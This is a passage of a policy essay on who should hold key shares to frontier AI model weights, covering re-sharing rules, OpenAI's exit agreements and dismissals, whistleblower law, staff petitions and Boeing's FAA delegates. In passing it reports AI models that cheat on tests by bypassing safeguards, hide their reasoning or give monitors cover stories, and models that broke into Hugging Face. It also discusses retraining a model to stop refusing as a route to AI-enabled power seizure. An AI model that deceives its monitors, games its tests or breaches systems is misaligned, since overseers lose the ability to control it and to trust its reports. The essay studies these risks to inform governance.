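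In the 3-of-5 case, this kind of re-sharing needs three old shares, and the chief executive has only two willing keyholders. Dismissing the others doesn't help him, because he would still be one share short. If he could persuade three keyholders to re-share, he could also persuade them to open the weights, so control over re-sharing gives him no additional power.

He could still try to get the third signature by making the replacement look routine. He might dismiss one of the three who refused, wait a month and ask the remaining four to approve a successor. The two of them who also refused his request may sign without asking why their colleague left, because people leave companies all the time. The successor then becomes the third vote for opening the weights. Keyholders would therefore need to treat a change of membership as carefully as a request for the weights, and to know why each person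 left.

### What consent to re-sharing costs

Re-sharing has to happen often. If 15 percent of staff leave each year, and departing keyholders destroy their shares, there is about a 46 percent chance that at least three of five keyholders will be gone after four years. If nobody had re-shared in that time, the company would permanently lose access to its locked copy. A company would probably keep a backup key for this reason, and whoever controls the backup can bypass the keyholders.

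A rule that requires existing keyholders to approve any replacement also protects bad keyholders. Someone who sells secrets, or who refuses every request out of spite, keeps her share until enough of the other keyholders agree to replace her. One share cannot open the weights, so a single bad keyholder does limited damage, but three of five could refuse to unlock the model until the company met their demands.

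A dismissed keyholder's share may also end up with the company, depending on how it is stored. If it is on a company laptop or a card that works without a PIN, the company gets it when she is dismissed, and a chief executive who collects enough shares this way can use the key without anyone else's agreement. If she keeps it at home, the company may sue to get it back, since employment contracts usually require departing employees to return company property and confidential material.

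Hardware also has to enforce the consent requirement, because running servers hold copies of the weights. The secure weight module that Gekker and colleagues propose could store the list of keyholders and accept changes to it only with a joint signature from the current group. No such device exists yet, so a company determined to replace its keyholders could still do it.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

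In May 2024 the news site Vox reported that OpenAI had made its employees' vested equity conditional on their silence. Many employees earned more from units that gave them a claim on OpenAI's profits than from their salaries. Under their onboarding papers, anyone who left had to sign a "general release" within 60 days or lose their units, even those that had already vested, which is unusual.

A general release is usually a promise not to sue, but the one OpenAI presented to departing employees also included a lifelong promise not to criticize the company and a confidentiality clause that covered the agreement itself. OpenAI could also keep former employees out of its tender offers, which were the only way to sell the units. Few employees seem to have paid attention to the release clause when they joined.

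Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, refused to sign. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that he was risking nearly $2 million in vested equity. OpenAI then said it would not take vested equity from people who declined to sign. Altman said he had not known about the provision and was embarrassed by it. Later that month the company dropped the promise from its standard exit papers and released most former employees from it.

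In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter on the right to warn the public about advanced AI. They complained that broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing concerns, and that whistleblower laws did not help because those laws focus on illegal activity and many of the risks they feared were not yet regulated.

An agreement like OpenAI's would still have let a keyholder refuse a request, but it would have discouraged her from explaining her dismissal to anyone afterwards, including the colleagues who must decide whether to approve her successor. The amount at stake would have grown with every year she stayed. Kokotajlo's case shows that an employee can defy such a threat successfully, but as Sayidali and colleagues point out, OpenAI backed down because of press coverage, and the law offered him little protection.

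### The dismissals of October 2026

Around October 1, 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety staff: Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the Hugging Face investigation, and Wang had helped lead OpenAI's work on safety cases.

OpenAI says an internal investigation found that the three had mishandled sensitive information. In its first statement, quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026), the company said they had done so "outside established company procedures" and had broken the trust its work depends on. OpenAI also described a pattern of misconduct. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (2026) mentions reports that some of the material may have gone to an outside AI safety organization. In its statements to Forlini, OpenAI did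 not connect the dismissals to METR or to the Hugging Face investigation.

The researchers replied on October 8 with a letter to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, its Safety Advisory Group and its Mission Advisory Council. They denied leaking to The Information, which had reported in September on a supposed new model design whose reasoning would be harder to monitor. They wrote that the article had undermined their own work, which aimed at limiting such designs across the industry. Korbak and colleagues then answered for each person:

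- **Korbak** said the investigation had no precedent, that OpenAI was writing its policies as it went along, and that he had tried to follow them as they stood. He said OpenAI told him, in a conversation and not in writing, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote.
- **Balesni** had been seeking commitments from several companies to keep AI reasoning readable. He said that board members and senior executives knew of this work, that he checked with his managers, and that he removed sensitive details before sharing material.
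- **Wang** had access to an executive's email for recruiting. She said she had asked the IT department to remove the access, which it failed to do, and that she then opened a sensitive message by accident and reported it to the executive within minutes.

They also objected to rumors that they had shared a board-level memo, because nobody at OpenAI had raised the matter with them. Balesni wrote separately that OpenAI had dismissed them for putting safety ahead of the company's short-term interests.

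OpenAI responded the next day that the breach of trust went "beyond what's outlined in the letter" (quoted in Welborn, 2026, *OpenAI Says Three Fired Safety Researchers Got The Boot*) and that it does not dismiss people for raising concerns. It gave no further details, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

Both sides agree that OpenAI dismissed the three and that its stated reason was the handling of information. The researchers also accept that Korbak and Balesni dealt closely with outside organizations and that Wang opened an email she should not have been able to see. The two sides disagree about whether the rules at the time forbade what the researchers did, and about what else OpenAI found. OpenAI calls its policies clear, while Korbak says they were still being written. The written policies from August and September would settle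 part of this. OpenAI may have good reasons for keeping its other findings private, such as confidentiality, but its silence makes the accusation impossible to check.

None of the three held a key, and neither side says that any of them had refused an order, so the case is not evidence that OpenAI punishes refusals. It does show how quickly a safety researcher can lose access. By his own account, Korbak was told in a meeting with OpenAI's head of safety that the company no longer trusted him, and a security guard took his badge and walked him out. The three appealed to the oversight bodies only after they had lost their jobs.

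Suppose they had been three of five keyholders. If OpenAI had controlled re-sharing, it could have replaced all three that day, and the new majority would have been appointed by the people who made the dismissals. If re-sharing had required three old shares, OpenAI would have needed at least one of the people it had just dismissed to cooperate. That would be a sensible safeguard if the researchers' account is right, but if OpenAI's is right, the company would have needed the cooperation of someone it had good reason to distrust. The designers of such a scheme have to choose a rule before knowing which kind of dismissal will occur.

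Other dismissals at OpenAI raise the same difficulty. In 2024 it dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, an ally of Ilya Sutskever, and accused him and a second researcher, Pavel Izmailov, of leaking information. Woo and Palazzolo, in *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking*, could not establish what the two had supposedly leaked. In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about children's safety. The company said it dismissed her for sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues say that almost nobody in her position could prove retaliation.

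These few cases come from one company and drew attention because they were contested, so they are weak evidence of how often safety staff lose their jobs unfairly. But anyone who handles secrets every day has probably broken some rule, so an employer that wants to remove a keyholder can often find a genuine reason. Dyck, Morse and Zingales found that most employees who publicly exposed a fraud lost their jobs or duties. A keyholder who is dismissed for refusing has no reason to assume that her employer would give her refusal as the cause.

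### What the law protects

Suppose a company orders a keyholder in San Francisco to unlock an unreleased model for a partner whose security she considers poor. The order is dangerous, but no statute forbids it. She refuses, and the company dismisses her the next morning.

| Rule | Does it protect her refusal? | What it does protect |
|---|---|---|
| At-will employment (US default) | No | Refusal to commit a crime, through an exception made by courts |
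| California Labor Code section 1102.5 | No | Refusal to break a law or regulation; reports of suspected violations |
| California's SB 53 | No | Safety staff who report catastrophic risks or violations of SB 53 |
| US AI whistleblower bill (not yet law) | No | Reports of a "substantial and specific" danger |
| EU whistleblower directive | No | Reports of breaches of EU law |

Most American employees work at will, so an employer may dismiss them for any reason the law does not forbid, or for no reason. California's courts made an exception in 1980 in *Tameny v. Atlantic Richfield*, in which an employee said an oil company had dismissed him for refusing to help fix gasoline prices. Employers in California cannot lawfully dismiss someone for refusing to commit a crime, but the exception does not protect an employee who refuses to do something only because it is dangerous.

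Section 1102.5 of the state's Labor Code goes further by forbidding retaliation against an employee who refuses to take part in activity that would violate a statute, rule or regulation. A keyholder who refused to help a chief executive hack a rival would have a strong claim. A California appeals court held in 2019, in *Nejadian v. County of Los Angeles*, that the activity must actually be unlawful, so this protection does not cover someone who refuses an order in the honest but mistaken belief that it is illegal. The section gives more protection to employees who report a suspected violation to the authorities or a superior, because they need only reasonable cause to believe there is one. A keyholder who is unsure of the law would therefore be safer if she both refused and sent her manager a written account of the suspected violation.

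The section is easier for employees to use than most retaliation laws. Once the employee shows that her protected act contributed to the dismissal, the employer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. Since 2024, state law has also presumed retaliation when an employer acts against an employee within 90 days of her protected act, although the employer can rebut this.

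SB 53, California's law on frontier AI, took effect in January 2026. It covers employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, a group that includes safety staff and might include a keyholder from another team. The law protects them if they tell the state attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company about a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk. Sayidali and colleagues criticize the threshold for such a risk, which is more than 50 deaths or injuries, or $1 billion in damage.

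The statute's definition also fits insider capture poorly. Apart from help with weapons of mass destruction, it covers models that escape control, or that commit cyberattacks or serious crimes without meaningful human oversight. If a chief executive personally directs a model to attack someone, the model has human oversight. The attack would still be illegal, so section 1102.5 would protect a keyholder who refused to help.

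SB 53 can still make a dangerous but otherwise lawful order illegal. It requires the largest developers to publish and follow a safety framework, which must cover how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorized transfer by insiders or outsiders. If a company commits in its framework to send weights only to partners who meet a certain security standard, sending them elsewhere would violate the framework and therefore the statute. Refusing to help would then be a refusal to break the law, which section 1102.5 protects. I have found no court ruling on this combination, and a company can weaken its framework if it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days. Even so, a precise public commitment about who may unlock the weights would give keyholders more legal protection than a vague one.

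Congress has not passed an equivalent federal law. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. In June 2026 he and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections, extended to contractors, as an amendment to the annual defense bill. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) reports that by mid-October the House had passed its version of the defense bill, while the Senate's had cleared only the Armed Services Committee. A draft of a broader bipartisan bill, the Great American AI Act, has its own whistleblower rules.

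Grassley's bill would protect employees who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, even if they can't point to a violation. Sayidali and colleagues give the example of the Hugging Face breach. It is unclear whether current law would have protected an OpenAI employee who foresaw the breach and warned the government. The bill covers reports made inside the company as well as to the government, and bars contracts that force disputes into private arbitration. But it protects only people who disclose a danger, so the keyholder in San Francisco would have to warn someone about the partner's security as well as refuse, and then show that she was dismissed because of the warning.

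The European Union's whistleblower directive protects people who report breaches of EU law, and since August 2026 it has explicitly covered the EU's AI Act. It also covers acts that defeat the purpose of EU rules without strictly breaking them, which could include some dangerous but lawful orders. If an employer punishes someone who has reported a breach, the employer must prove that it acted for another reason. The directive is of little use to an employee in California. A keyholder in Germany would often be better protected by ordinary employment law, because an employer with more than ten staff needs a valid reason to dismiss anyone who has worked there for over six months. Refusing a lawful order can be a valid reason, unless the keyholder's contract makes refusal part of her job.

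All of these laws work slowly. A court may award a dismissed keyholder back pay or even reinstate her, but her replacement can unlock the weights in the meantime, and no court can undo that. Legal protection can make people more willing to refuse, and the risk of a lawsuit may make a company hesitate to dismiss them. But whether a keyholder's refusal still blocks access after she is dismissed depends on the rules for re-sharing the key.

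### Visas, references and a small field

A keyholder still depends on her employer in some ways after she leaves. Many AI researchers in the United States work on H-1B visas, which tie them to a sponsoring employer. Someone who loses that job generally has at most 60 days to find another sponsor, change status or leave the country. Under OpenAI's old exit terms, a keyholder on an H-1B would have had to decide in the same period whether to sign away her right to criticize the company. A colleague with a green card who had the same opinion of a request could refuse it with much less risk.

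A reference matters more to a safety researcher than to most engineers, because her next employer will also give her access to secrets. OpenAI publicly accused Korbak, Wang and Balesni of a breach of trust, and any laboratory considering them will have read the accusation. The field is also small. Korbak had worked at Anthropic, Wang had led a team at the UK's AI Security Institute, and Balesni was a founding member of Apollo Research, which tests AI models. Outside the big companies, much of the work is evaluating those companies' models, and an evaluator that needs a company's cooperation may hesitate to hire someone the company has just dismissed.

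Good AI researchers may have little to fear from dismissal because they are so scarce. In January 2026 Thinking Machines, the company Mira Murati founded after leaving OpenAI, dismissed its co-founder Barret Zoph for what she reportedly called "unethical conduct". Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI immediately hired him and two colleagues, so the accusation evidently did not deter his new employer. California also refuses to enforce most non-compete clauses, so a researcher there can move to a rival the next day.

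However, Zoph's case is weak evidence of how a safety researcher who refused an order would fare. He was a senior researcher of the kind companies compete for, and OpenAI said it had been working on the hire for several weeks, so he already had somewhere to go. A company recruiting someone to build better models may overlook a quarrel with a former boss, but it has less reason to overlook a reputation for blocking decisions. A keyholder who refused on principle might appeal to a rival that wants to look safer, though its leaders would know that she could refuse them too.

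The reply probably holds for well-known researchers with savings and permanent residence, but not for a junior employee on a visa with unvested equity. A company that wanted compliant keyholders could choose people in the junior employee's position without threatening them.

Good job prospects elsewhere do not keep the weights locked either. They make keyholders less afraid of dismissal, but they also make it easier to resign over a request instead of staying to refuse it. If the company controls re-sharing, the chief executive can replace a keyholder who resigns, just as after a dismissal.

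## When staff have opposed their leaders

AI company employees spoke out in 2026 despite the money at stake and the fear of dismissal. They signed petitions about military work and the pace of AI development, and some told reporters that their companies' newest models were too dangerous to release. This counts against the view that staff simply follow management. How well it predicts the behavior of keyholders depends on what the employees risked or lost by each action, and on whether their leaders really disagreed with them.

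### Military contracts

In February 2026, current and former employees of OpenAI and Google signed a petition, "We Will Not Be Divided". They opposed the use of their companies' AI for mass surveillance or for weapons that can kill without human oversight, as Lee (2026) reported for Business Insider. More than 600 people signed, according to WrittenlyHub's *600+ Google and OpenAI Employees Just Signed a Joint Letter*. Earlier that month, nearly a thousand Google workers had urged the company to end its contracts with US immigration and border agencies.

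OpenAI made a deal with the Pentagon despite the petition. Aidan McLaughlin, a research scientist at the company, wrote in a post with nearly 500,000 views that he did not think the deal was worth it. Staff seem to have had more influence at Anthropic, which was in its own dispute with the administration. Its researchers complicated the company's efforts to reach an agreement with the Pentagon, according to *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026).

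The objectors at OpenAI could criticize the deal but could not withhold the model. Keyholders might have been able to withhold it if the Pentagon had wanted its own copy of the weights. If the Pentagon only sent requests to a model already running on OpenAI's servers, a key to the stored file would not have let them block its use.

### A president's political donations

OpenAI's staff had more success with a smaller demand. The company's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife had given $25 million to Leading the Future, a pro-AI super PAC (a US political group that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections). In May 2026 employees pressed OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, to explain the company's relationship with the group. One employee described the meeting to Transformer for its article *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future*.

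*How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) reports that on June 1 another executive, Jason Kwon, showed staff a blog post before it was published. Employees were pleased that the post distanced OpenAI from the super PAC. But Transformer found that one of the group's operatives had called OpenAI a "corporate funder" with "a say".

Fearn (2026) reported in *OpenAI Employees Are Funding a Political Fight Against Their Own President* that seven employees also gave more than $215,000 to Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC that backs candidates who want tighter safety rules. That was less than 1 percent of what the Brockmans had given to the other side. Stan (2026) reported in *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* that Brockman told staff at the end of September that he had no plans to give a second $25 million. He called the matter "so much of a distraction".

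Staff who worked on this also say they helped move OpenAI from resisting regulation to supporting a transparency bill in Illinois and an independent auditing bill in California. An OpenAI spokesperson told Curi that the speed of the company's technical progress drives its policy positions. Public hostility to AI was also growing, so staff were one of several pressures on the company.

Curi attributes the researchers' influence to their scarcity. The most sought-after can earn hundreds of millions of dollars, and an OpenAI investor told her that chief executives must prioritize safety to keep them. Most safety staff don't have that bargaining power. OpenAI dismissed Korbak, Wang and Balesni the same week as Brockman's retreat, and Curi read this as a sign that the company's tolerance for dissent has limits.

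Brockman gave up a donation that the company didn't need. No employee had to disobey an order to apply any of this pressure, and no executive lost access to a model because of it.

### "Pacing the Frontier"

The largest staff action of the year was *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement published on July 28, a week after OpenAI revealed that its models had broken into Hugging Face. In it, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies warned that their employers might be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the results. They wrote that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone, so they asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

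Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signers, said they wanted the option of slowing down later (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

A copy of the list of signers that akrolsmir (2026) made on the day of publication, in *Pacing the Frontier*, has 1,134 names, including 533 from Anthropic and 330 from OpenAI. A slightly higher count from that evening, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, put the signers at about 9.8 percent of Anthropic's staff and 3.3 percent of OpenAI's, based on LinkedIn headcounts. The total had reached 1,324 by August 2, according to Willison. If OpenAI's share of the signers stayed the same, about 385 of its employees had signed by then, still less than 4 percent of the company. In 2023, 97 percent of OpenAI's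 staff had signed the letter demanding Sam Altman's return.

The signers were hardly defying their leaders. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed, as did OpenAI's chief scientist and its head of safety, and both companies endorsed the statement. Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape its wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The signatures are therefore evidence that many staff share their leaders' worries, but not much evidence of what staff would do if their leaders disagreed with them.

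Nearly a quarter of the signers (267 of 1,134) withheld their names. Some may simply dislike publicity, but the proportion is striking for a petition that their employers supported. A keyholder who refuses to provide their share usually could not stay anonymous, because the person asking can see whose share is missing.

The mild wording also makes a signature hard to interpret. thezvi praised the statement because people could sign it without agreeing about how dangerous AI is. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns against building superhuman AI, accused the signers of "softpedaling" for much the same reason. The Decoder found that some signers who left comments had serious doubts. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberately slowing AI would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but he preferred having a plan to a panicked response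 in a crisis.

In September, Altman told an all-staff meeting that OpenAI was considering slowing its frontier development and that he hoped other companies would follow, according to Sina's *OpenAI将踩下AI“刹车”* (2026). OpenAI has since said it will advocate for international approaches to deciding "when and how development should slow or stop". The petition may have contributed, but the Hugging Face breach, which Altman said had already forced the company to pause training, would have been reason enough without it.

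When employees published an earlier open letter in June 2024, Axios' *Open letters won't slow the AI juggernaut* predicted that it would fail, because the companies had raised too much money to change course. The 2026 signers did better, since their employers agreed with them within a day, though a company gives up little by endorsing a request to the government.

### Warnings about unreleased models

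The people behind the November 2026 warnings disagreed with their leaders more openly, though most did so anonymously. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, more than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI told Mills (2026) that many employees no longer believed the companies could safely release their strongest internal models, and that some wanted the companies to stop training new ones.

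Staff who opposed their leaders gave technical reasons. Models that learn by trial and error get better at cheating on their tests, sometimes by bypassing safeguards. The most advanced internal models have hidden their reasoning or produced cover stories for the people monitoring them. Several employees thought executives no longer understood how serious the risks were, and researchers feared that executives would choose profit over safety.

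It is unclear how many of the two dozen were employees, or how many of those employees worked on safety. OpenAI replied that it had adopted new requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold models back even if that hurt the company, and that it had delayed part of a recent model's training to improve security. Neither company credited its staff with these decisions.

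Some of the people Mills interviewed would like to keep the strongest models inside the companies and sell only products built on them. This would protect the public from outsiders who might misuse a model, but it would also leave a few insiders with abilities that nobody else has, which is the condition for insider capture. Anthropic's spokesperson similarly said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". A keyholder who can block a release but has no say over internal use might therefore reduce the risk of public misuse while increasing the risk of insider capture.

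### Many hands

*AI-Enabled Coups* argues that anyone seizing power has needed many people to cooperate, and that AI could do their work instead. This is another argument for staff keyholders, and it doesn't depend on their expertise. The need for cooperation helped stop a coup in Germany in March 1920, when Wolfgang Kapp, backed by army units, took over the government quarter in Berlin. Civil servants ignored his orders, workers across Germany went on strike, and central bank officials refused to hand over money without an authorized signature. Kapp fled after four days.

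A similar check exists inside an AI company. An executive who wants to misuse a model today needs engineers to prepare, run and maintain it, and any of them might refuse or tell others. Those jobs are already changing. In June 2026, according to Axios, Anthropic disclosed that Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the company's internal code.

In January 2026, Anthropic published a constitution for Claude that describes how the model should behave and that Anthropic uses in training. It contains the same argument about the "many hands" that a seizure of power needs. Anthropic wants Claude to think of itself as one of those hands and to refuse to help anyone concentrate power illegitimately, even if the request comes from Anthropic.

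Whoever controls a model's weights can retrain it until it stops refusing orders, which nobody can do to a soldier. Anthropic's constitution also covers only its general-access models, so a specialized internal model might never have learned to refuse. Key shares would help if several people had to approve any retraining or any use of a model without guardrails. A leader who wanted an obedient AI would first have to persuade the key holders, and their refusal would protect the model's ability to refuse.

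Key shares could also preserve influence that staff are likely to lose. Brookings' *Researchers United*, an essay by a venture capitalist who invests in AI, argues that researchers have power over their companies because so few people can do their work. If AI systems learn to do that work, companies will no longer worry about threats to resign. A key share doesn't depend on its holder's usefulness as a researcher, so it is a good way to follow Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar's advice that employees keep some influence after AI can replace them.

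Staff would need to get the keys soon, while their employers still depend on them. The companies would also have to give up control over re-sharing.

Five keyholders are a poor substitute for the thousands of people a dictator once needed. A chief executive might choose all five, whereas Kapp couldn't choose Germany's civil servants. A large group also finds it harder to keep a secret. If each person who learns of a plan has an independent 0.5 percent chance of exposing it, a plan that involves 1,000 people has about a 99 percent chance of coming out, compared with 2.5 percent for a plan that involves five.

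Staff opposition has also been an unreliable check on leaders. Many coups have succeeded because soldiers and officials obeyed, and a study by Dyck, Morse and Zingales suggests that employees who know about a corporate fraud often keep quiet. Key shares improve on this in one respect, because a keyholder can refuse by doing nothing, while opponents of the Kapp Putsch had to strike or disobey.

### From petitions to refusals

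Most of the 2026 dissenters, like the signers of the 2023 letter, acted alongside others, and an employer that punished all of them would lose hundreds of people. Leaders have more reason to pressure a keyholder, because her refusal stops them from acting, while they can ignore a petition. Public dissent alone did not always end a career. McLaughlin was still at OpenAI in July, when he signed "Pacing the Frontier", five months after he criticized the Pentagon deal.

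Dissenters are probably a minority, but nobody has measured how many there are. The petition is a poor guide to their number, because some people who would refuse a dangerous request never signed it and some signers might well approve one. According to thezvi, senior and well-known researchers signed at a much higher rate than other staff. Keyholders chosen from this group might be more willing to speak up than the average employee, but they would also include executives.

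People who disagree strongly with their company often leave it, and a keyholder who resigns in protest gives up the power to refuse access to the weights. Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, signed the petition in July, then resigned in September and publicly attacked the company's safety practices. Jasmine Wang, another signer, was one of the three researchers OpenAI dismissed in October. *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) reports a former OpenAI researcher's estimate that nearly half of the staff who had once worked on the safety of highly advanced AI had left.

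Over time, this could make a group of keyholders more compliant even if the company never tries to influence who is in it. Suppose half of a company's potential keyholders are critics of its leaders, and that 30 percent of the critics leave each year compared with 10 percent of the others. If nobody new joins, critics will make up about 38 percent of the group after two years and 27 percent after four. Brookings is more optimistic and expects people with similar ideas to replace those who resign. That may be true of new hires in general, but the company decides whom to hire, and perhaps which of them get keys.

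In *Ten people on the inside* (2025), Buck Shlegeris, who leads Redwood Research, considers a bleaker situation in which a company is rushing to build powerful AI, its leaders care little about the risk of losing control of it, and perhaps ten employees take that risk seriously. These employees could not win expensive concessions, but they could introduce safety measures that cost the company little and cause colleagues little trouble, such as monitoring the company's own AI systems. Shlegeris wants researchers to prepare such measures in advance.

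People who share his worry disagree about whether the ten should stay. By staying, the ten would lend their skills to a reckless company and might make it look more careful than it is. If they left, nobody inside would watch the systems or know enough to warn outsiders. Coxon's colleagues at Anthropic faced a similar choice, and several publicly endorsed his concerns but kept their jobs.

Key shares would give the ten more power than Shlegeris expects them to have. In a 3-of-5 scheme, any three of them who held shares could block a request, however much it mattered to the company. But the company he describes would be unlikely to choose them as keyholders. If it picked five keyholders at random from a staff the size of OpenAI's, the chance of picking any of the ten would be about one in 200. They would need to hold the keys before their leaders stopped caring about safety, or a law would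 have to require the company to include them.

### Unelected keyholders

The public has no say in who works at an AI company, which is an objection to giving staff any power over decisions that affect everyone. Some people in Washington already think researchers have too much influence. Any deal between the companies and the government will have to satisfy the companies' top scientists, according to Curi, and policymakers complain that the companies keep changing their position on regulation. A source close to the administration told her that researchers had "neutered" OpenAI, although a White House official called the company an incredible partner.

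That complaint was about people who could only argue and threaten to leave, and it would apply more strongly to people who can refuse outright. Suppose an elected government signs a lawful contract for a model, and three employees block it because they dislike the government's military policy. The company chose these employees, they don't answer to voters, and they probably have similar backgrounds and opinions. Some staff accept the principle behind this objection. Jason Wolfe, an OpenAI employee who signed the petition, strongly agreed with the company's position that democratic processes should decide the pace of AI progress, according to thezvi.

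The chief executive is unelected too, but she answers to a board that can dismiss her, whereas a keyholder whom nobody could overrule or replace would answer to no one. A better reply to the objection that keyholders are unelected is that they can only withhold the weights, not use them, so their power is much narrower than an executive's. A wrongful refusal could still leave a hospital or a power grid without help during a cyberattack.

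The many-hands argument suggests limits on when keyholders should be able to refuse a request. Most people expect soldiers, though unelected, to refuse an order to fire on peaceful protesters, but few would accept soldiers who refused every lawful order they disagreed with. Similarly, a company could let keyholders refuse a request that breaks the law, violates its published rules or comes from someone without the authority to make it. For other requests, a keyholder with a moral objection could step aside and let a substitute decide.

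Under such a rule, employees who opposed OpenAI's Pentagon deal could have blocked it if it had broken a published limit on military use, but not merely because they thought it was wrong. The rule would make staff keyholders easier to defend to the public, but it would also deny them the right to refuse a dangerous request that no law or company policy forbids, such as one to send weights to a partner with poor security. The company would have to cover those dangers in its rules beforehand, and its leaders would have a large say in what the rules include.

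A careful leader could also exploit the rule by seizing power through steps that are each lawful and have an ordinary business reason. The keyholders would then have no grounds to refuse any single request. Broader grounds would let them act on a pattern of requests, but would also give unelected people more discretion.

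## Employees who hold approval powers in other industries

Aircraft makers and drug companies already employ people who can refuse an approval their own company wants. The organization that looks after the master key of the internet's domain name system instead gives the credentials to outside volunteers and bars its own employees from holding them. All three arrangements have written rules on when a keyholder may refuse, and two have a public record of how well the rules worked.

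### Boeing employees who act for the regulator

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must approve the design of every new airliner before an airline can fly it. The agency has too few engineers to check everything, so for more than 50 years it has let qualified people at the manufacturers do some of the checking. Under the current system, which dates from 2005, the FAA authorizes a company as a whole, and a special unit of the company's employees acts for the government. Boeing's unit has more than 1,000 people, who approve designs, witness tests and inspect aircraft. At the time of the 737 MAX, they were called authorized representatives.

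Boeing pays these representatives, but when they do the FAA's work, the law treats them as separate from Boeing and requires them to act independently of it. Boeing must give them enough authority and make sure nobody interferes with them, according to the FAA's *Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes Expert Panel Review Report*, which a panel of outside and government experts completed in 2024.

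Boeing's engineers assemble evidence that a part meets a regulation. A representative then decides whether the evidence is good enough, and the FAA reviews some of these decisions, chosen according to risk. The FAA is supposed to handle new or safety-critical designs itself. On the 737 MAX, it delegated 28 of 87 approval tasks to Boeing in 2013 and 79 of 91 by November 2016, four months before it certified the plane. Two of the planes crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people.

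The best evidence on how the representatives fared comes from a survey that Boeing ran in November 2016. A whistleblower gave it to Congress, and it appears in the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). More than 520 members of the unit took part. Of the representatives who answered, 39 percent said they had experienced undue pressure, 80 percent of them more than once. They mentioned heavy workloads, tight schedules and the confusion of being both the FAA's representative and Boeing's expert on the same subject.

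The committee's Democratic staff wrote the report, but the figures are Boeing's own, so partisanship can't explain them. They do not show how many representatives gave in to pressure, or whether any approval was wrong as a result. Dennis Muilenburg, Boeing's chief executive at the time, pointed out that 97 percent of those surveyed understood the process for reporting pressure. That is compatible with the other figure, because people can know how to report pressure and still feel it.

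Some representatives objected, but only inside the company. The committee found several cases in which representatives did not pass safety information to the FAA because no rule required them to. Business Jet Traveler describes instances from 2016 in which a representative raised concerns at Boeing, but the FAA did not hear of them and the design did not change enough. A staff keyholder at an AI company could be in the same position if she explained her refusal only to her manager. The company could then look for someone more willing, and nobody outside management would know she had objected.

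The representatives also depended on the FAA's support, which they did not always get. The committee reports that senior FAA managers sided with Boeing against the agency's own technical experts over a rudder cable on the MAX and lightning protection on the 787. FAA staff later told the panel that Boeing and FAA managers had made agreements that overruled Boeing's representatives and the FAA's oversight team without consulting either.

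#### What changed after the crashes

In 2020 Congress made it illegal for supervisors at an airliner manufacturer to interfere with the work of employees who represent the FAA, with civil penalties for violations. Congress also required the FAA to approve new members of the unit in which these representatives work. Boeing had largely been choosing them itself. In 2021 Boeing separated the unit's administration from the design engineers and the business divisions, and in 2022 it appointed an ombudsperson to advise representatives.

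The expert panel, which the same law created, read more than 4,000 pages of Boeing documents and conducted over 250 interviews. It concluded that the restructuring had reduced but not removed opportunities for interference and retaliation. Boeing could still punish a representative through her salary or furlough ranking. Some representatives said their leaders had treated them differently after they raised concerns, or had given them new assignments they hadn't asked for. Others still reported to their old supervisors, even though the new organization chart showed otherwise. A supervisor who set a representative's pay could also take part in the annual review of her work for the FAA.

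The panel asked Boeing for figures showing whether its reforms had worked, but Boeing had none. As a side effect, the reforms had made some engineers reluctant to talk to representatives about compliance, because an argument might look like interference. The FAA accepted all 53 of the panel's recommendations in a September 2024 statement, *Review Panel's Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations*.

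In September 2025 the FAA proposed fining Boeing about $3.1 million for violations between September 2023 and February 2024, well after the restructuring. The agency alleged, among other things, that a Boeing employee from outside the unit had pressed a representative to sign off on a 737 MAX that the representative had found noncompliant, in order to meet a delivery schedule. If the allegation is right, pressure continued after the reforms. The case also shows how a regulator and a published standard helped the representative, because the FAA could check the plane against the rules to see who was right.

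AI company keyholders have no such regulator behind them. A Boeing representative uses authority delegated by the government, while a staff keyholder would have only the authority her employer gave her, unless a law gave her more. Boeing's work is also slower, since certifying a plane takes years, and the FAA can ground unsafe planes, as it did with the MAX. Nobody has a similar power over a stolen or misused copy of a model's weights. The comparison holds best for ordinary commercial pressure, such as a request to approve a launch that is behind schedule, because Boeing's representatives described that kind of pressure.

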